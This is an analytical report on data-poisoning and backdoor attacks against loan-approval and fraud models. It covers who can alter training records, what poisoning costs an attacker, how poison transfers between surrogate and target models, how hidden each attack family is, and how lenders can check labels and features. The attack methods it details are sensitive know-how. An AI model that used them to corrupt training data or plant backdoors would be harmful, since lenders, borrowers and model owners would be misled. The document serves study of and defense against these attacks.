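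This proof can fail for the kind of backdoor that suits a loan file. In the example with the rare purpose code, honest loans don't affect the code's weight v, so the error is flat in that direction and fine-tuning on clean loans alone would leave v at 40 forever. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, does remove the backdoor. If each step shrinks v by 0.1%, v halves after about 700 steps. In an image classifier, the trigger shares most of its parameters with ordinary pictures, so clean training also disturbs the backdoor. The results on images may therefore make backdoors in simple credit models look more fragile than they are.

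Ordinary backdoors also faded in research on continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks one after another. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) planted three well-known kinds while a network learned its first task, and all three had failed after two or three more tasks. They then designed two longer-lasting versions, tied to parts of the network that later training barely changes. Poisoned records alone are not enough to plant these. For one version, the attacker must alter how the training program calculates its error, and for the other, control the training for one whole task.

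Poisoned data alone can be enough to plant a backdoor in some models. In *Attack on Prompt* (2025), Nguyen, Tran and Ho study image classifiers that keep a large pretrained network fixed and learn only a small set of extra inputs for each task. Companies might use this method when they collect data from several suppliers and can't store it for long. The attacker is one of the suppliers, can't see the model and labels every picture correctly. The attacker prepares the trigger on a surrogate model that goes through similar updates. The backdoor reached success rates of up to 100%. The classifiers' ability to retain old tasks probably helps them retain the backdoor too.

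Nguyen and colleagues noticed that a trigger prepared on a surrogate model can sometimes also fool a clean model. In those cases the poison contributes nothing and the result is a deployment-time attack, so they changed their method to avoid this.

All three of these studies update a model using only new data. A lender that retrains from scratch on its whole file includes the poisoned records every time. Honest loans will gradually dilute a shift in the cutoff, as they did for the toy lender, but not a backdoor whose trigger no honest borrower uses. The backdoor will come back at every retraining until somebody finds the poisoned records and deletes them.

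## Who can write to an approval system's training data

Suppose an applicant to the toy lender earns $4,000 a month and pays $2,400 of it toward debts. The debt ratio is 60, which is above the lender's cutoff of 50, so the lender should refuse. But the model could receive a ratio of 40 instead. The applicant might claim to earn $6,000. The credit bureau, a company that collects borrowers' debts and payment histories from many lenders, might leave out a loan with payments of $800 a month. Or an engineer at the lender might change the script that calculates the ratio so that it ignores loans of that kind.

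The same false number can do very different amounts of damage depending on who enters it. An applicant can falsify one record per application, the bureau can falsify the records of everybody it reports on, and the engineer can falsify the entire file. The applicant's false number arrives in a new record, so it counts as instance-level poisoning if that record reaches the training set. Falsification by the bureau or the engineer is feature-level poisoning because they change the features of records that already exist or that other people's applications create.

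### From application to training set

Lenders organize their data differently, but a loan record usually passes through points like these:

| Point | What goes into the record | Who can write it | Family this permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application form | Stated income, job, purpose of the loan | Applicant or broker | Instance-level |
| Bureau and bank data | Debts, payment history, account balances | Bureau, bank or other data supplier | Feature-level |
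| Identity images | Photographs of a face and a document | Applicant | Instance-level |
| Labels on identity images | "Genuine" or "fake" | Annotator or checking software | Label-level |
| Derived features | Debt ratio, averages | Engineer | Feature-level |
| Repayment ledger | Payments, and so "repaid" or "defaulted" | Borrower, by paying; staff, by typing | Instance-level for the borrower, label-level for staff |
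| Fraud decisions | "Fraud" or "legitimate" | Investigator or fraud software | Label-level |
| Final training file | The choice of records | Engineer | All three, and deletion |

An applicant can change credit bureau data without breaking into any system. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) explains how criminals build a credit history for a synthetic identity, an invented person who often has somebody's real Social Security number. The first lender usually refuses the application because there is no credit history, but its inquiry makes the bureau open a file, which then serves as evidence that the person exists. The criminal can also pay someone with good credit to add the invented person to their account. ID Analytics, a fraud-prevention company, estimated that nearly half of synthetic identities used this method. Any lender that later buys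 the bureau's data receives the improved history as a feature.

Borrowers can sometimes change a label too. The Federal Reserve describes fraudsters who run up charges and then claim that someone stole their identity, so that the lender removes the charges. If the lender also removes the default from its training file, an outsider has changed the lender's training data with a false complaint.

Fraud labels can be wrong without an attack, so finding wrong labels doesn't prove that someone poisoned the data. According to the Federal Reserve, many losses from synthetic identities are recorded as ordinary credit losses because the lender never realizes that the borrower didn't exist. A fraud model trained on those records learns to classify such applicants as legitimate, and a credit model learns from the defaults of fictitious borrowers.

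An attacker can also poison a lender's records through the scripts that process them. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, notes that poison inserted during preprocessing can survive later checks because rescaling and compressing the data tend to hide it. It also counts AI agents with access to internal data as a new kind of insider. Anyone who takes over an agent that cleans or labels records gets the same access as an employee who does that job.

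The table leaves out the vendor that supplies a finished model, such as a network for comparing faces, because the vendor doesn't need access to the lender's records. It can poison its own training data before the sale, and the lender could then check every one of its own records and find nothing false.

### The prerequisites in the survey

Zeng and colleagues give a different prerequisite for each type of poisoning. Label-level poisoning requires historical labels the attacker can reach or a weak annotation channel, such as outsourced labeling. Feature-level poisoning requires inputs the attacker can modify upstream or access to the output of data engineering. Instance-level poisoning requires only the ability to inject a few records during retraining. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the requirements for upstream access are stricter for label-level and feature-level attacks.

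For a stranger, it is mostly right that instance-level poisoning requires the least access. A lender accepts applications from strangers and later trains on the loans it makes to them, so a stranger can add a record just by borrowing. But this is partly true by definition, because any false value a stranger submits with a new application counts as instance-level poisoning.

An employee may find it easier to change labels than to add records, even if the reverse is true for an outsider. Someone who can edit the repayment ledger could relabel a hundred defaults in an afternoon. Adding a hundred borrowers would be more work, because each would need an application, a bureau report and a payment history that agree with one another.

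Weak annotation channels matter less for loans than for fraud cases and identity images, because the label "repaid" depends on the borrower's payments rather than an annotator's judgment. Hershkovitz, citing Jha and colleagues, suggests that 3% to 5% of annotators working together could systematically change a model's behavior. The attack in that study succeeded with 2% of the labels, but the attacker could choose them from the whole dataset. Annotators can mislabel only the items they receive, so a small group might never see the ones that matter most.

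### What a repaid loan costs the attacker

A stranger who wants to add a repaid loan to the training set has to get approved first, because selective labels normally keep refused applicants out. A lender partly removes this barrier if, like Upstart, it links its old applications to similar loans taken elsewhere. A refused applicant could then produce a "repaid" label by borrowing from a more lenient company and paying that loan back.

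The attacker also has to make the loan payments, because lying on the application and then defaulting makes the lender stricter. If the applicant with the false ratio of 40 gets the loan and defaults, the toy lender's average for defaulted loans drops from 75 to 68 and its cutoff drops to 46.5. Ordinary application fraud therefore usually works against anyone who wants bad loans approved, though it could suit a competitor who wants the lender to turn away good customers.

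To see what repayment costs, imagine 100 one-year loans of $2,000 at 20% interest, repaid in equal monthly installments. (These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real lender.) Each installment is about $185, so each loan costs $223 in interest:

100 × (12 × $185.27 − $2,000) ≈ $22,300

The attacker needs 100 identities that the lender will accept. The lender supplies the $200,000, but the attacker has to keep it available for the payments. A criminal with 100 accepted identities could instead keep the money, so repaying costs $222,300 more than defaulting at once.

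If the lender lets borrowers repay in full after a month and counts those loans as repaid, early repayment would reduce the interest to about $3,300. It would also produce the labels much sooner, but a hundred new customers who all repay after a month would be easy to notice.

Otherwise the labels take a year to arrive. Sending the 100 loans one at a time, which moved the toy lender's cutoff to about 70, would take a century. Sending them all together gives the attacker one round of poisoning, and they would make up only 0.1% of a file of 100,000 loans. At Upstart, if each monthly payment counts as a repayment event, their 1,200 payments would be about 0.001% of the total. An attack on a small group of borrowers, or one that uses a rare trigger, could still work with so few records, but the general cutoff would hardly move.

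Labels arrive much faster in fraud detection. In the simulation by Paladini and colleagues, an accepted transfer was immediately labelled legitimate. With weekly retraining, an attacker could therefore get up to 52 rounds of poisoning in a year, and would earn money from each falsely labelled transfer instead of paying interest. If the bank corrects its records when the victim complains, though, the false label lasts only until then.

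A company that trains on the identity images its own software has accepted will add a successful fake to its data as "genuine" straight away, again without a year of payments. If people label the images instead, the attacker has to fool them or work with one of them.

### The access that researchers assume

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the access assumed in poisoning research with practice, using a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of the respondents, 71.6% said third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public. A backdoor attacker needs access to the training data and must also be able to submit inputs to the finished model. Only 4.7% of respondents allowed outsiders both kinds of access.

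They then compared the answers with earlier research. Of the 16 poisoning papers they took from an earlier survey, 13 let the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three allowed even more. They added one more paper, whose attacker altered less than 10%. For backdoors, 20 of 32 papers assumed 10% to 30%, and the rest assumed less than 10%. As a rough measure of what an attacker could alter in practice, they used the share of training data that came from public sources:

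| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that alter this much | Practitioners who get this much from public sources |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 20.4% |
| 10% to 30% | 13 | Under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | Under 30.3% |

About a fifth of the practitioners didn't answer this question, and the last two figures are estimates because the questionnaire used different ranges. Still, the range researchers studied most was the least common in practice.

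This is good evidence that many experiments are too generous to the attacker, but it is weaker evidence about lending. A lender may use no public data and still get every record from an applicant. The survey also counted clients, like employees, as people within the company, so its figures for third parties don't cover borrowers. Its questions covered access in general, but a borrower can add a record without being able to read any of the others. Only 4.8% of the sample, or about 13 people, worked in finance or insurance.

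*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, which focuses on image recognition, supplied all but one of the papers for this comparison. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) criticizes some attacks for requiring control of the entire training set, when a real attacker would probably control only a few samples. In lending, a data partner may be an exception. The partner in the study by Chen and colleagues supplied about half of the features for every borrower, so it could alter every record without exceeding its normal access.

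Nearly half of the practitioners (48.1%) took models from third parties and trained them further on their own data. Limiting who can write to the training file doesn't remove the risk for companies that do this, because the model they start from may already be poisoned.

### Attackers and incidents

Hershkovitz lists eight kinds of possible attacker, from governments and criminal groups to hobbyists. For a lender, employees and data partners have the easiest access, and criminals have the clearest financial motive. Hershkovitz also writes that criminal groups now sell data poisoning as a service, but doesn't name any.

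There is much better evidence that criminals can get invented people approved. According to the Federal Reserve, they apply to one lender after another until one, sometimes a high-risk lender, accepts. They repay on time for months or years, which raises their credit limits, then borrow as much as they can and disappear. ID Analytics estimated that traditional fraud models had missed 85% to 95% of the applicants it identified as synthetic. In a follow-up paper, the Federal Reserve (2020) cites an estimate that this kind of fraud cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016, a fifth of their credit losses.

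These criminals already do most of what an instance-level attacker would have to do, including repaying loans. But they do it for the money, and any change to the model is a side effect. That change may not help them, because their final default counteracts the effect of the loans they repaid. The average loss per synthetic identity in 2016 was $15,000, so a gang with 100 well-established identities could expect to make about $1.5 million by disappearing with the money. Poisoning would be worthwhile only if it brought in more than that or didn't interfere with the theft.

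A recent criminal case illustrates what an insider could do to loan data. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced charges against executives of Tricolor, a company that lent money to car buyers with poor credit, accusing them of falsifying loan data to deceive the banks that financed the company. According to the law firm Cadwalader's summary of the indictment, Tricolor presented loans it had already written off as performing and manually entered fake customer payments in its ledgers. Prosecutors said this had become the company's "routine manner of business" (ABC News, 2025). The founder and the former chief operating officer pleaded not guilty in January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Tricolor Founder, Ex-COO Plead Not Guilty to Fraud Charges*, 2026).

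If the allegations are true, any model trained on those ledgers would have learned from defaults labeled as good loans. Label-level poisoning changes data in the same way, although the alleged purpose here was to deceive banks, not to influence a model.

Reports of deliberate poisoning are rare in any industry. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, and only two described a case. One gave few details. The other reported that employees who labeled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work. Practitioners who dismissed the threat most often said that outsiders couldn't access their data, but these employees had access through their jobs.

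Hershkovitz presents four "real-world" cases, none of which involves a lender. Two were research demonstrations, one on large web datasets and the other on a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. In the third, a Russian-linked network placed more than 1,900 links to its websites in Wikipedia, which AI companies use as training data. The fourth is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users sent it offensive messages, and within 16 hours it was producing similar ones. Tay shows that strangers can poison a system without breaking in, but the messages it learned from were free to send and took effect almost immediately. The memorandum's section on finance describes possible harms, such as biased credit scores, but names no incident.

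There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone poisoning a lender's approval model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the two surveys together included about 20 people from finance, and lenders have little reason to publicize an attack. Hershkovitz adds that poisoning in finance would look like a change in economic conditions. To document a case, an investigator would have to find the false records, show that they changed the model's decisions and establish that somebody intended this. Intent may be the hardest to prove. One practitioner in the 2022 survey described a malware detector that got worse because a badly configured filter had made one family of malware too common in its training data. An attack might have had much the same effect.

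## Computing cost and transfer between models

An employee who can edit the repayment ledger still has to choose which loans to relabel. If the employee can change two of the toy lender's eight labels, there are 28 possible pairs. Retraining the model with each pair relabeled in turn would show that relabeling the defaults at 60 and 70 works best, raising the cutoff from 50 to 61.7.

There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose which ten of 1,000 loans to change. Retraining the model once for each choice would take about 8 billion years at a million retrainings a second.

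### One optimization inside another

In all three families, the attacker picks an altered dataset D̃ and the victim then trains on it:

maximize J(w\*) over the allowed D̃,

where w\* is the w that minimizes L(D̃, w)

Here w stands for the model's parameters, L for the error that training minimizes and J for the attacker's success. J might be the model's error on honest applicants, the score it gives a particular applicant, or the approval rate for applications that contain a trigger. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* covers general damage, targeted attacks and backdoors with one formula of this kind.

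The attacker can't calculate J without knowing w\*, and every change to D̃ produces a new w\*, so evaluating each candidate attack in principle requires one full training run.

Finding the best set of label flips is NP-hard, so attackers settle for a good one. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) describes a greedy method that finds the single most damaging flip, keeps it, then looks for the next. On the toy lender, this takes 8 + 7 = 15 retrainings instead of 28 and finds the same pair. For ten flips among 1,000 loans, it takes 9,955 retrainings. The greedy method can miss flips that do little damage alone but a lot together.

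Feature values can change by small amounts, so the attacker can follow a slope instead of trying every option. Each point added to any of the toy lender's ratios raises the cutoff by an eighth of a point, and nobody has to retrain the model to know that. Most models have no such simple rule. But at w\* the gradient of L is zero, and if a feature x changes slightly, the parameters must move just enough to bring it back to zero. This gives

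dw\*/dx = −H⁻¹G

where G describes how x changes the gradient. H, the Hessian, is a table of the second derivatives of L, with a row and a column for every parameter.

Inverting H takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, and storing it takes memory proportional to the square. A logistic regression with 100 weights requires roughly a million steps. A neural network with a million parameters requires 10¹⁸ steps and 4 terabytes of memory, and the attacker would have to repeat the calculation as the poison changes.

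Several methods reduce this computation. An influence estimate calculates the response once, on the clean model, and assumes that it stays the same. This assumption holds exactly for the toy lender's ratios, but in most models the estimate becomes less accurate as the change grows. Feature collision skips the inner training by assuming that only the network's last layer will change. A backdoor with a fixed trigger needs no optimization, but according to *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, it may be less effective and easier to detect.

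An attacker can also use a surrogate when the target model has no slope to guide the calculation. In a decision tree, for example, a small change in a feature usually leaves the answer unchanged and occasionally reverses it. The attacker can instead design the poison on a smoother model, as Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) point out in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*

### What the survey's symbols count

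Zeng and colleagues compare the computing costs of the three families using formulas that count different things:

| Attack | Cost in the survey | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-level, chosen flips | N log N | Comparisons needed to sort N records by profit | 20 million for a million records |
| Label-level, random flips | N | Records to go through | 1 million for a million records |
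| Feature-level, forecasting | k³ | Steps to solve for k editable past values | 125 for five values |
| Feature-level, clustering | m log m | Steps to add m altered records to a clustering | About 130,000 for 10,000 records |
| Instance-level | "Negligible inference overhead"; training cost grows with diffusion steps or rounds of injection | Extra time the finished model takes per decision; steps or rounds needed to make and insert the poison | None given |

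The cubic formula gives the fewest operations despite its higher exponent, because k is very small. The model in the attack on gas prices used only five past values. Even if k were 1,000, an ordinary computer could do the resulting billion operations in seconds. Sorting a million records takes about a second. The clustering attack repeats its step 110 times, for about 15 million operations in total. None of these computations is large enough to stop an attacker. For a million records, N log N is only 20 times N, a difference that Zeng and colleagues treat as a fundamental trade-off.

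The formulas also leave out most of the computation. Gallagher and colleagues had to train a clean model and run a trading simulation before they could sort anything. Training a small network with 10,000 weights for ten passes over a million records takes about 6 × 10¹¹ operations (roughly six per weight per record per pass). That is 30,000 times as many as the sort, but it still takes only about a minute. At a minute per training run, the greedy search's 9,955 retrainings take about a week.

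Zeng and colleagues give no formula for the computation that instance-level poisoning requires, but they note that training takes more of it as the number of diffusion steps or rounds of injection grows. They also list the finished model's speed, but this doesn't distinguish the families, because a poisoned model of unchanged size makes decisions as fast as a clean one, whether the attacker flipped labels, edited features or added records. Poisoning slows a model down only in special cases. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* mentions "sponge poisoning", which is designed to do so, and a decision tree may need extra branches to fit false records.

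The computation needed to design instance-level poison varies widely. Copying a record and changing its label takes almost none. In the recommender attack, the attacker had to train two neural networks before forging users. Demontis and colleagues optimized up to 125 added records, and their method typically needs about a hundred steps. If they optimized each record separately and retrained the model once per step, they would need 12,500 training runs. Each step also tries up to 20 step sizes, so the total could be much higher. Training is quick with 500 honest records, but if each run took a minute, 12,500 runs would take nearly nine days.

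Computing is a minor expense for a borrower. The 100 repaid loans in the earlier example cost $22,300 in interest, enough to pay for more than 9,000 hours of computing at $2.44 an hour, the highest hosting price in the estimate by Salem and colleagues.

### Poison designed on a surrogate

Zeng and colleagues argue that label-level and feature-level attacks often rely on rigid optimization and so have "tighter bounds on cross-algorithm transferability". Random label flips are an exception because they involve no optimization. Their survey reports no transfer results for its four instance-level examples, and its table describes feature-level disruption as stable across clustering algorithms, which, if true, would mean it transfers well between them.

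Demontis and colleagues explain when poison should transfer. For each model there is a direction in which changing the poison does the most damage. If θ is the angle between the surrogate's direction and the victim's, then for small changes

damage from poison designed on the surrogate ≈ cos θ × damage from poison designed on the victim

Poison designed on a surrogate does full damage if the directions match, half if they are 60 degrees apart and none at 90 degrees.

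Researchers tested transfer between models that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 500 honest training records and up to 125 poisoned ones (20% of the total). This was instance-level poisoning because the attacker added records, and it aimed to raise the overall error. The researchers designed the poison on four kinds of model, each in a simple and a complex version, then tested it on the same models and on random forests and neural networks.

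Surrogates generally worked best when their complexity matched the victim's, and closer directions went with better transfer. In some cases, poison designed on the surrogate did more damage than poison designed on the victim itself, because a smoother surrogate can lead the search to a better solution. Instance-level poison doesn't transfer to every model either. Random forests were "quite robust", and neural networks resisted poison designed on the simple linear models.

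For feature-level poisoning, the clearest results come from the image benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues. In its smaller test, 25 of 2,500 training pictures contained slight changes, and only the last layer of each network was open to retraining. The attacker had one network and designed the poison on it. Schwarzschild and colleagues then tried the same poison on two networks of other types. They repeated the test on a second collection, TinyImageNet:

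| Attack | CIFAR-10, attacker's own network | CIFAR-10, unseen networks | TinyImageNet, attacker's own network | TinyImageNet, unseen networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

This is strong evidence of poor transfer for attacks that rely on one network's internal representation of a picture. All three attacks alter a picture to move its representation closer to the target's, but another network computes a different representation. Changing a debt ratio in a loan file doesn't depend on any network's internal representation.

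Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the training set while keeping the poisoned share at 1%, and found no consistent trend in how well the attacks worked. Success rates at 1% poisoning therefore can't be compared directly between studies, which makes it hard to rank the attack families from separate papers.

There is less evidence on whether label-level attacks transfer between models. Zhao and colleagues mention an attack that chooses label changes by solving the two-level problem, and describe it as transferable to models the attacker can't see. Gupta and colleagues found label changes for loan applicants that usually worked even when the attacker didn't know the victim's training method, but their results cover only linear models.

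### The same false record in five models

Many lenders use decision trees, and two studies from 2026 tested poisoning attacks on trees and other models for tabular data. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) took a record that a model classified correctly, copied it exactly and gave the copy the wrong label. The copy replaced a randomly chosen record in the data, so the attack both adds and deletes a record. Alparslan then checked whether this changed the model's decision about the original record.

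The test covered 30 datasets, each with at most 2,400 training records. Three of the five models train on those records: a random forest, logistic regression and CatBoost, which builds a series of trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The other two, TabICL and TabPFN, are tabular foundation models, which their developers train in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. A user then supplies labeled records along with a new case, and the model predicts the label for that case without further training.

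This table shows the share of decisions that changed, on average and on the one dataset named "credit":

| Model | All data, 1 copy | All data, 3 copies | All data, 5 copies | Credit, 1 copy | Credit, 3 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.7% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| TabPFN | 65% | 97% | 99% | 15% | 73% |
| TabICL | 53% | 94% | 99% | 3% | 90% |
| CatBoost | 52% | 93% | 99% | 20% | 85% |
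| Logistic regression | 1.8% | 5% | 9% | 3% | 3% |

A copy with the correct label changed none of the three trained models' decisions, so the false label was responsible. The attacker needs no surrogate and no knowledge of the model, only the target's features and write access to the data. An outsider couldn't add such a copy by taking out a loan, because a lender that refuses the target would also refuse an identical applicant.

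The forest's result follows from how it trains. Each of its 100 trees learns from a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains any given record about 63% of the time. The tree then splits the data until every group has only one label. Because the target has the same features as the copy, the trees whose samples include the copy, about 63 of the 100, give the target the wrong label. A single copy failed against only 16 targets, all of which had an unpoisoned duplicate in the data.

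That 63% hardly depends on the size of the file, so one record should have the same effect on a forest with these settings even in a file of a million loans, as long as no honest borrower has identical features. A lender can keep a single record from deciding the outcome by requiring each group to contain, say, at least 20 records. CatBoost's trees were only six levels deep, with at most 64 groups each, which probably explains why one copy had less influence on it.

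Demontis and colleagues found that poisoning did little general damage to forests, but here forests were the easiest models to fool. The two results are compatible because a forest can isolate a false record without changing its predictions elsewhere. Demontis and colleagues suggest that this ability limited the general damage, but it also lets one false record control the decision about one applicant.

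CatBoost and TabICL have nearly identical average results, but they were vulnerable on different datasets. On pulsar data, one copy changed 59% of CatBoost's decisions and none of TabICL's. On speech data, it changed 23% of CatBoost's and 98% of TabICL's. Across all 30 datasets, the rank correlation between the two models' results was 0.10, compared with 0.80 between TabICL and TabPFN. An attacker who tested one copy on a different kind of model from the real one would learn almost nothing about whether the attack would work.

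Alparslan chose datasets on which both foundation models did well and left every model at its default settings, so the averages don't show which type is safest in general. Logistic regression was also the least accurate of the five models to begin with.

The other study, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), compares TabICL with XGBoost, another model made of successive trees, on 24 datasets. Flipping the labels of the most central records lowered XGBoost's accuracy from 86.2% to 81.4% and TabICL's from 88.8% to 85.5%. Placing one mislabeled record at the center of a class lowered each model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The label-level attack thus damaged two very different models and did more harm than the instance-level one, though it also changed more records.

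*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes XGBoost in its label-flipping and backdoor experiments, but only as a control trained on clean data, so it does not test whether poisoning transfers to XGBoost. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports strong transfer on a loan dataset, but for deployment-time attacks rather than poisoning. Attacks designed on a different neural network worked as well as attacks designed on the foundation models themselves. The best surrogate, the model on which an attack is designed, may also differ between the two kinds of attack. Demontis and colleagues found that deployment-time attacks transferred best when designed on simple surrogates, whereas in poisoning it mattered more that the surrogate resembled the target model.

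### Measured results and extrapolation

The table below separates measured results from claims that still depend on extrapolation. It can't be used to rank the three families, because none of these studies compares all three on the same data, with the same budget and the same victim models.

| Family | Computing the poison | Measured transfer | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-level | Almost nothing for random flips; one trained model, a simulation and a sort for Gallagher and colleagues; thousands of retrainings for a greedy search | Flipping central records cost XGBoost 4.8 points and TabICL 3.3 (*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*) | That flips chosen on a surrogate would work on a lender's boosted trees |
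| Feature-level | About 125 steps for five past prices; 110 rounds of clustering for Sonic | Bullseye polytope fell from 85% to 8.5% on unseen image networks (Schwarzschild and colleagues); Sonic ruined some clusterings and barely touched others | That the poor transfer between image networks also applies to loan models |
| Instance-level | Almost nothing for a copied record; perhaps 12,500 or more training runs for optimized records; two trained networks for forged users | One copied record changed 98.7% of a forest's decisions, 52% of CatBoost's and 1.8% of logistic regression's (Alparslan); optimized records did little general damage to forests (Demontis and colleagues) | That this family transfers better than the other two, as Zeng and colleagues suggest |

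## Stealth: what each family leaves for a defender to find

An inspector reading through the toy lender's loans would probably notice the three invented borrowers with the rare purpose code, because all of them repaid despite very high debt ratios. The real loans at 49, 52 and 54, which an attacker took out and repaid to raise the cutoff, would look like any others. The inspector could also check the labels, measure the model's accuracy or trace a bad decision back to its cause. An attack can survive one of these tests and fail another, so "stealth" has at least four meanings:

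| Attack on the toy lender | Record looks normal | Label looks right | Overall accuracy holds | Cause is hard to trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default at 60 relabeled as repaid | Usually, in a large file | Until someone checks the payments | Depends on how many labels change, and which | No, if the ledger is intact |
| Default's ratio changed from 60 to 80 | Yes | Yes | Usually, if there are few edits | Yes, unless the lender kept the application |
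| Three invented loans with the rare code | No | No, because nobody made the payments | Yes | No, once someone suspects the code |
| Real loans at 49, 52 and 54, all repaid | Yes | Yes | At first | Yes, because every value is true |

Overall accuracy is a poor way to tell the families apart. In the network-traffic experiments of *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, TabPFN and TabICL classified more than 99% of ordinary traffic correctly when 5% of the labels were false. With 20% false labels, TabPFN was still 98.9% accurate, while TabICL had dropped to 88%. Poisoning just ten of 2,000 records gave a backdoor a success rate of 96% on one model and 99.7% on the other, with little effect on how they classified ordinary traffic. Alparslan also found that up to five mislabeled copies of one record hardly changed performance on other records. The type of model matters too, since label flips hurt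 linear models more than a random forest in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*.

Zeng and colleagues rate the stealth of label-level poisoning as medium, feature-level as high and instance-level as very high. Their table combines stealth with persistence, and the reasons they give have little to do with whether a check would find the poison. For label-level poisoning, they cite amplification through "temporal recursion in autoregressive setups", which describes the price forecaster in their feature-level family. For feature-level poisoning, they claim stability across clustering algorithms, which Sonic's results contradict. For instance-level poisoning, they say that triggers can be physical objects and that biases survive retraining.

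A medium stealth rating is reasonable for label-level poisoning if the lender has a reliable ledger. No single rating suits instance-level poisoning, because it includes both exact copies, which a simple search finds, and real loans that contain nothing false.

### Checking labels

The most direct check is to recalculate each label from the repayment ledger. The lender adds up the payments on a loan, applies its own definition of default and compares the result with the label in the training file. This would catch the relabeled default at 60. Some mismatches have innocent causes, such as a borrower paying late or the lender removing a default after a complaint of identity theft. Software can easily compare millions of loans, so most of the work is in investigating the mismatches. If somebody has falsified the ledger itself, as prosecutors allege at Tricolor, the lender has to compare the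 ledger with the money that arrived in its bank account.

Another method compares each loan with similar ones. The lender finds the k loans with the closest features and calculates

suspicion = number of those loans with a different label / k

With k = 3, the nearest neighbors of the relabeled default at 60 are the loans at 40, 70 and 80. Two of the three defaulted, so the relabeled loan scores 2/3. No other loan in the file scores above 1/3, so a rule that flags scores above 1/2 finds the false label with no false alarms.

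Neighbor checks work better for fraud labels on images than for repayment labels, because borrowers who default can look like borrowers who repay. Suppose a file of 100,000 loans includes 5,000 defaults, all by borrowers who had looked like good risks. Most of their neighbors repaid, so the check would flag nearly all the correctly labeled defaults. It would miss a default that someone had relabeled as repaid, because the false label would match the neighbors. Goldblum and colleagues describe a defense that gives every record the most common label among its neighbors. In this file, that defense would relabel the defaults as repaid and make the lender approve riskier applicants, which is what an attacker would want.

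How well these checks work on images depends on how the defender measures similarity. Dey and Islam used the neighbor score, with k = 20, to look for the 1,500 false labels in their backdoor experiment. When they compared pictures using the internal numbers of a network trained on the poisoned labels, the check did barely better than guessing. For dogs relabeled as cats, it ranked a random false label as more suspicious than a random correct one only 54.6% of the time. This rose to 96.7% when they used a public image network that wasn't trained on those labels. The poisoned network had learned to treat the mislabeled dogs as cats, so it placed them near real cats. The debt ratios and incomes in a loan file don't have this problem because they aren't calculated from the labels.

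They also tried comparing each picture with the average of each class. A picture is suspicious if it resembles another class's average more than its own's. The table shows how many correctly labeled pictures, out of 48,500, each method had to delete to catch 90% of the false labels:

| Check | Trucks relabeled as deer | Dogs relabeled as cats |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages, public network | 69 | 2,082 |
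| SPECTRE, poisoned network | 8,555 | Never reached 90% |
| Activation clustering, poisoned network | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Largest errors of the poisoned model | 14,382 | 29,393 |

SPECTRE looks for pictures that deviate from the rest of their class in unusual directions, and activation clustering splits each class into two groups.

A check with a better detection score doesn't always produce a safer model. On the dog pictures, a method called Confident Learning ranked false labels slightly better overall than the class averages did (95.9% against 95.1%). But after Dey and Islam deleted the same number of pictures with each method and retrained, the backdoor still worked 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning and 25.7% with class averages. The detection score covers the whole ranking, while a defender deletes only the records at the top. A lender choosing between checks should therefore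 compare the models each one produces.

Some older corrections assume that labels flip independently and with equal probability. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) points out that this may not hold in practice and develops a training method for labels an attacker has chosen to do the most damage.

### Comparing features with their source

If somebody raises a debt ratio from 60 to 80, the lender has to recalculate it from the original application and credit report, using the same script as before, and compare the result with the training file. An income of $4,000 and debt payments of $2,400 give 60, so the 80 must be wrong. Checking the repayment record won't reveal the change, because the borrower really did default.

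Here, too, there are innocent explanations. The credit bureau may have corrected its report, or the lender may have changed its definition of income. To tell these apart from tampering, the lender has to keep the original documents and old versions of its scripts.

If the originals are on paper or with another company, the lender may only be able to check a sample. When a share q of the records is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

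1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of records are false, checking 300 at random will find at least one about 95% of the time. If 0.1% are false, the same chance requires 3,000 checks, and if only ten in 100,000 are false, it requires about 26,000. Sampling can therefore uncover widespread tampering but will probably miss an attack on a single applicant.

The comparison also can't detect errors that were already in the source. If the bureau left out a loan, the training file will still match the bureau's report, and the lender would need a second source, such as bank statements, to find the omission.

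### SAGE and verified examples

Clean-label pictures, which are poisoned but correctly labeled, are harder to check because there may be no original to compare them with. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes most training-time defenses as largely ineffective against them. In a test that *SAGE* cites, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the clean-label pictures.

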